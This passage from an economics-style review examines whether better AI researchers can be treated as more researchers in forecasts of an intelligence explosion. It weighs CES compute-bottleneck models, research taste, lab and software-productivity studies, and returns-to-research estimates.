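| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | no limit |

The choice of ρ greatly affects the ceiling but barely changes the effect of doubling the labour. The weights matter much more for a comparison with two people. With ρ at −0.2, doubling the labour multiplies progress by 1.67 if computing has a weight of a quarter, but by only 1.18 if it has a weight of three-quarters. Davidson assumes that the weights are equal.

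The formula treats all labour alike. If a system twice as able as a person just supplies two people's labour, it makes 1.40 times one person's progress, and so do two people who never duplicate each other's work. To make twice the pair's progress, the system would have to supply about ten people's labour, compared with four if computing were no constraint. However able it became, it could never pass 32. (Serial steps, or Trammell's limit on how many researchers a field can use at once, could reduce the gain from extra people further.)

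A better researcher might also get more out of the computers. If the system learns twice as much from each experiment, the effect is the same as doubling K. With both inputs doubled, progress doubles:

Y = [0.5 × 2^(−0.2) + 0.5 × 2^(−0.2)]^(−5) = 2

The system then makes 43% more progress than the pair, and the ceiling rises from 32 to 64. A second person with ordinary judgement has this effect only by talking the first out of a bad experiment.

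### Research taste

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* separates research taste from programming. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, and a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that can do the best human researcher's whole job, including deciding what to try. In Davidson's example, 30 times the labour raises progress only about fourfold, even if all the labour is coding.

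The same forecasters later built the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. In this model, automated coding speeds up research until the shortage of computing power for experiments becomes the main obstacle. Improvements in coding then matter less and less, and the forecasters expect any explosive growth to come mainly from better taste. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments a laboratory can carry out:

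research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model calculates throughput with a CES formula like Davidson's, with a ρ of about −0.155. Taste is outside that formula, so doubling taste doubles research effort no matter how scarce computers are. This is an assumption of the model, and nobody has shown that taste works this way.

A researcher's taste is measured here as the value they get from each experiment, relative to the median researcher. The model assumes that taste is lognormal among people and that someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times the median value. About one researcher in 20 would then have at least twice the median taste, so a system with twice the median taste would be good by human standards but not unprecedented.

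The model treats a laboratory's overall taste as the average of its researchers' taste. Hiring a hundred more people with average taste leaves that average unchanged, so headcount alone can't improve taste. But an average probably underrates the best people, because a researcher with excellent taste can also choose experiments for colleagues. It may also underrate groups, since several people who criticise one another's plans can make better choices than any of them would alone.

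In the model, taste matters most once AI does all the research. Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power or coding. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

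The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The forecasters say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. They estimated how quickly AI taste will improve based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. A survey they used to check the shape of the human distribution had 12 respondents. The formula also extrapolates to taste far above any human researcher's. Before the model applies its upper limit on taste, the formula implies that a system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's.

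Researcher quality is also hard to measure directly. Epoch AI, in an essay on highly paid AI researchers, knows of no good way to quantify it, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks. It adds that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A company that hires one may save the cost of repeating those experiments, and outsiders can't easily distinguish the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of good taste.

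Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has models pick the better of two research proposals and compares their choices with researchers' ratings. Human experts score 77% on its main measure. They score 83% on a more common measure, but it covers only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The score also doesn't measure how much research progress a better choice produces. Picking the better proposal might save a week in one case and two years in another.

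Laboratories can make up for a shortage of experiments with better taste, but they can also buy more computers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power keeps growing at current rates, and in most of its simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. The paper suggests that AI will become extremely powerful even without superhuman taste.

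### Why the ceiling may be higher

Davidson's ceiling of 32 is only an example, and some economic evidence points to a lower one. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research.

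Estimates of how easily labour replaces capital come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily. Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but that seems optimistic if they need experiments to find out which methods work.

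His most relevant objection here is that economists' estimates cover only the effect of adding workers to a business, not of having smarter ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

In the formula, with ρ at −0.2, a sixfold increase requires 100 times the labour. At −0.4 it is impossible, because the maximum increase is 5.7 times. So if the eight researchers are right, either one top researcher does as much thinking as 100 median ones or top researchers also get more out of the same computers. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it would mean that treating ability only as labour in the formula understates its value. But the survey collected only eight guesses, all about a hypothetical company.

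Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than computing power as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is decent evidence against a strict limit, but it doesn't rule out a looser one, because the number of AI researchers also grew and their extra work may have hidden a slowdown.

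Finally, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited research labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. Researchers he has talked to suggest that the extra labour could be used to design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones early. Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments, and one such route would be enough. He accepts that a sceptic could just insist that the maximum speed-up is low. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of computing power would do little to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could slow the later ones.

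### A test on four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond by buying a lot more computing per employee. If K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing, then for a company that keeps its costs as low as possible:

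ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

For example, suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. With a σ of 2, the company would use four times as much computing per employee and spend twice as much on it relative to wages. With a σ of 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much, and computing would take a smaller share of its budget.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing and that there is no ceiling. They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour brings no extra progress without more experiments.

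The two estimates have opposite implications, and neither is reliable. The first fell to 0.89, below the dividing line at 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. The second depends on how many large experiments the companies could run, which the data don't include. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

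They also treated all labour as equal in quality, so even a precise estimate would show only what happens when a laboratory hires more people, not whether better researchers need fewer experiments.

### More code and more progress

Software companies show more directly what happens when one part of the work speeds up. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

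The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2 a month. Part of that rise was company-wide and may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues attributed a 46% increase to AI by comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month. Two other methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

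The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers took over much of the work.

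The company therefore overcame the shortage of reviewers by changing how it reviewed code, much as Jones's explanation would predict. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't drop suddenly, but that is a crude check. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure the value of the extra code. They regard their results as an upper bound because the company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its use.

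A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the work further, through to software releases. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With the most autonomous AI tools, the number of code changes rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

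Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. As an illustration, an elasticity that low would cap the gain from unlimited AI effort at 26% in a CES formula with equal weights, though the true weights may differ. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total usage didn't increase, and MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match the releases.

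The new apps may have been valuable even though usage stayed flat, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may take users from a worse one. Releases may also lag behind coding, or each release may contain more than before. Still, anyone who measured only coding activity would have greatly overestimated the increase in software released to the public.

Anthropic's figures show a similar gap in AI research. Its employees estimated that their productivity had risen 12-fold, while growth in its capability index sped up only 1.9-fold. In Davidson's example, 12 times the labour would make progress about three times as fast. The comparison is loose, because the index doesn't measure software progress alone and the employees may have overestimated their gains.

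All these gains come mostly from doing more work in the same time. A developer with better judgement might realise that a planned feature is unnecessary and not build it, or find a design that needs half as many changes. That could improve the product, but it would lower the number of commits and pull requests, so these studies can't measure the value of better judgement.

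## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have to estimate how better judgement affects research progress, because each new AI system may be both a better and a cheaper researcher than the last. Most convert the improvement into additional effective researchers and put the total into the growth equation, which assumes that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Any mistake in the conversion carries over into the forecast.

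### When progress speeds itself up

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the supply of computers stayed fixed. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. Better software would let the AI do more research and improve the software further. But each improvement would use up an easy discovery, so the next one would take more work.

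A toy model illustrates this. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down because the workforce doubles each time but the work triples. If each halving instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third about 1.1. Progress in the model then becomes infinitely fast after eight months, though in reality physical limits would slow it down first.

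The returns to research effort, r, describe which of these cases applies. This number is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, it also determines how the doubling times change:

next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1)

In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when progress slows and 1.71 when it accelerates. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the first five doublings would take about ten months and make the software about 30 times as good.

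Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Its best guess for AI software, which allows for improvements missing from such data, is between 1 and 4. This falls to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computers stops growing, because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments every year.

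Most of the data measure how much less computing power a system needs to do the same thing, so they miss gains in what it can do. Forethought suggests that including new capabilities could as much as double r. It counts a gain in capability as one doubling if the gain raises the AI's total output of thinking as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

Under this rule, replacing every AI researcher with one who is twice as able counts as one doubling if each new researcher does as much research as two of the old ones, and as two doublings if each does as much as four. The forecaster has to supply that number first, so the forecast can't show how much more research a researcher with twice the ability does.

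### A tenfold acceleration, and the assumption behind it

Chan and colleagues apply the same condition to the growth equation. Once AI does all the research, the number of effective researchers, E, depends on the quality of the software, A. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles. If training becomes twice as efficient instead, a company gets a more capable system rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that E doubles in this case too. With E proportional to A, the growth equation becomes:

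growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With their average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. On that assumption, the roughly 8.5 doublings needed to make progress ten times as fast take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

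This would happen only if r stayed that high and research wasn't held back by something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90% intervals extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. Like the estimates of λ, the estimates of r may also be too high because computing power was growing at the same time. If so, r would be lower once the supply of computers was fixed.

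Chan and colleagues note that many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, which would instead make r higher than their estimate, but they don't calculate by how much. Suppose that the number of effective researchers is proportional to software quality to the power k. Progress then accelerates if k × λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues' assumption corresponds to k = 1. The table changes only k and keeps their values for λ, β and the first doubling time.

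| k | Effective researchers when software quality doubles | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 24% longer | never |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 53% shorter | 8 months |

So the value of a better researcher can determine whether there is an intelligence explosion, even if everyone agrees about λ and β. We can't tell from the historical data which row is right, because they show the effect of adding researchers, not of making researchers better.

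A steep relationship between ability and output doesn't guarantee a high k either, because k also depends on how much ability rises when training becomes more efficient. Suppose that doubling training efficiency makes a system only 20% more able, on a scale with a true zero. Output would then have to rise as ability to the power 3.8 for k to reach 1. Someone who believes that a doubly able researcher is worth ten ordinary ones could still expect progress to slow, if making a system twice as able is hard enough.

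### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli built his model because he doubted that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. He likewise doubts that enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one. He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency has the same effect as a larger AI workforce, but neither helps with a task that the AI can't do, just as adding more students doesn't help if none of them can invent a new kind of model.

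A fixed number of human researchers does whatever AI can't. The tasks combine through a CES formula like Davidson's, but here the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so the tasks with the least work done on them limit total output. The table applies his formula to one laboratory and gives its research output as a multiple of what its people would produce without AI.

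| Total AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output if the laboratory has only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

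Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. Tadepalli gives each its own version of r. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling in the bottom row of the table. Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates in the long run.

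For efficiency, he combines four estimates that disagree widely. The one he trusts most finds that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, and finds gains of about 9% a year. His weighted average is a growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. The number of staff at leading AI companies grows at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold:

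efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates, from the times people needed for 96 of METR's tasks, that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half the work, one doubling would leave them 20% and a second would leave them 8%. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then raises the ceiling about 11-fold, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

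The 60% depends on only 15 tasks, because Tadepalli fits the relationship to tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers the figure to about 30%. METR's tasks also involve less judgement than real research does, so the horizon may exaggerate the share of research that AI can do. If it does, the estimate of capability returns is too high and the forecast predicts progress that is too fast.

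To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved quickly enough for this but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it did in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest.

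In Tadepalli's model, holding the efficiency returns at or below 1 is enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, however quickly capability improves. At his central estimate, that would require cutting the returns by only about 6%. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government couldn't know whether it needed to cut them by 6%, by more than half, or not at all.

Tadepalli's model is designed to account for ability, yet it finds that the size of the AI workforce matters more, partly because of how he defines efficiency. He counts an AI's improvement at a task it can already do as greater efficiency, as if there were more copies doing the task as well as before. Enough mediocre attempts at a task therefore still equal one brilliant attempt, so the problem with Radford and the students recurs within each task. Tadepalli accepts this and finds it easier to believe about a single task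 than about research as a whole. It seems reasonable for fixing a bug, where several attempts and a good test can replace one expert, but much less convincing for choosing a research direction, which is the kind of task that distinguishes someone like Radford. The model also treats all human researchers as equally able, so it does not account for researchers as exceptional as Radford.

His estimates of efficiency measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so they leave out gains from exceeding that level. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing experiments, the true efficiency returns could be well above 1.07 and the forecast would be too slow. But the model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which would make the forecast too fast.

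### Fifteen per cent for each point

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to avoid converting ability into a number of researchers by asking how much total research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This question needs only differences between scores, so it doesn't matter that the index has no true zero.

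Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up without more people or computers, multiplies three numbers:

(returns to research effort) × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have roughly tripled each year. From the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, they estimate the third number at 6.5 if growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If returns are exactly 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, so those 4.5 points have to at least double the effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

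Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise the company's research productivity by at least 15%. Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

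Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, making engineers four times as productive wouldn't quadruple total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing models. If the gain applied only to that third, and computing's share of spending stayed the same, total effort would rise about 1.6-fold, or only 3% per point.

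However, an average since 2025 could hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional point to be worth more as models improve, so the threshold could be closer than 9% suggests. The employees who told METR in October 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive were using a newer internal model. If productivity really rose from fourfold to 12-fold over fewer than about seven points, the gain for each of those points was above the threshold. But both figures are people's estimates of their own productivity, and the two groups may not be comparable.

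This method makes no assumption about how many ordinary researchers equal one better researcher. If a new model does something that no number of old copies could do, the benefit should appear in the laboratory's productivity. But nobody outside the companies can measure that productivity well. When staff overestimate it, self-sustaining acceleration looks closer than it is. If each point is becoming more valuable, applying a past average to future models makes acceleration look further away than it is.

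Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which does convert ability into headcount. Here C is the model's capability, measured so that the index is its logarithm, and K is the computing power used to run AI researchers:

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. An estimate based on older research on trading training for running time puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3. One index point is then equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. A model ten points weaker could match a stronger one by running 4.5 to 20 times as many copies.

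In this version, the growth in research effort for each point is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. With a γ of 0.3, that share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold. With a γ of 0.15, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. Companies don't publish the share, although OpenAI says the part of its research computing used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months.

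The estimate of γ is out of date, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and a single γ can't be right for every task. In METR's experiment on training a small language model faster, which produced the "expenditure horizon", AI agents found easy improvements cheaply but made little further progress beyond a few thousand dollars a run, while spending on people kept producing gains for longer. When further spending on the old model adds nothing, no number of extra copies can match a better model that still makes progress. A γ estimated from tasks where extra copies still help would undervalue the better model in such cases and make the forecast too slow.

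### Objections to counting AI labour

A more basic objection is that AI labour may have no natural unit. The number of copies is a poor measure because, as Forethought points out, the first AI able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to produce as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Counting useful work instead avoids this error, but it brings back the original problem of how to compare a brilliant idea with a thousand routine ones.

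Measuring software quality involves a similar choice. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh doing the same work more efficiently against doing work that earlier systems couldn't do in a single number. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the finished system runs. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two equally.

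AI's abilities are also uneven, which a single total doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI helps improve only one of two algorithms that training depends on. Suppose each algorithm uses half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training still needs 50.5% as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further work on the same algorithm could then add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. A forecaster who counted the AI as general research labour during the spurt would expect the acceleration to continue.

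AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at most other work. A system could then do the work of many researchers at an AI company but only a few in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory.

Chan and colleagues defend the general approach by asking what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so research labour clearly matters. But the example covers only the number of researchers and their speed, which both have natural units. We can't infer from it what would happen if the same number of people worked just as fast but had worse ideas.

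The growth equation may also fail for very large amounts of labour, however that labour is measured. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. If Trammell's limit on how many researchers can be useful is low, forecasts that treat better AI as more researchers will overestimate the speed of progress when most of the improvement is in efficiency, because the extra copies would have nothing useful to do. They could still underestimate it when most of the improvement is in ability.

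AI companies could measure some of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents in place of some people to reduce the cost. They also propose a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could combine the two by giving some teams more copies of an old model and others a newer model at the same cost, then comparing how much each group improved a real training run.
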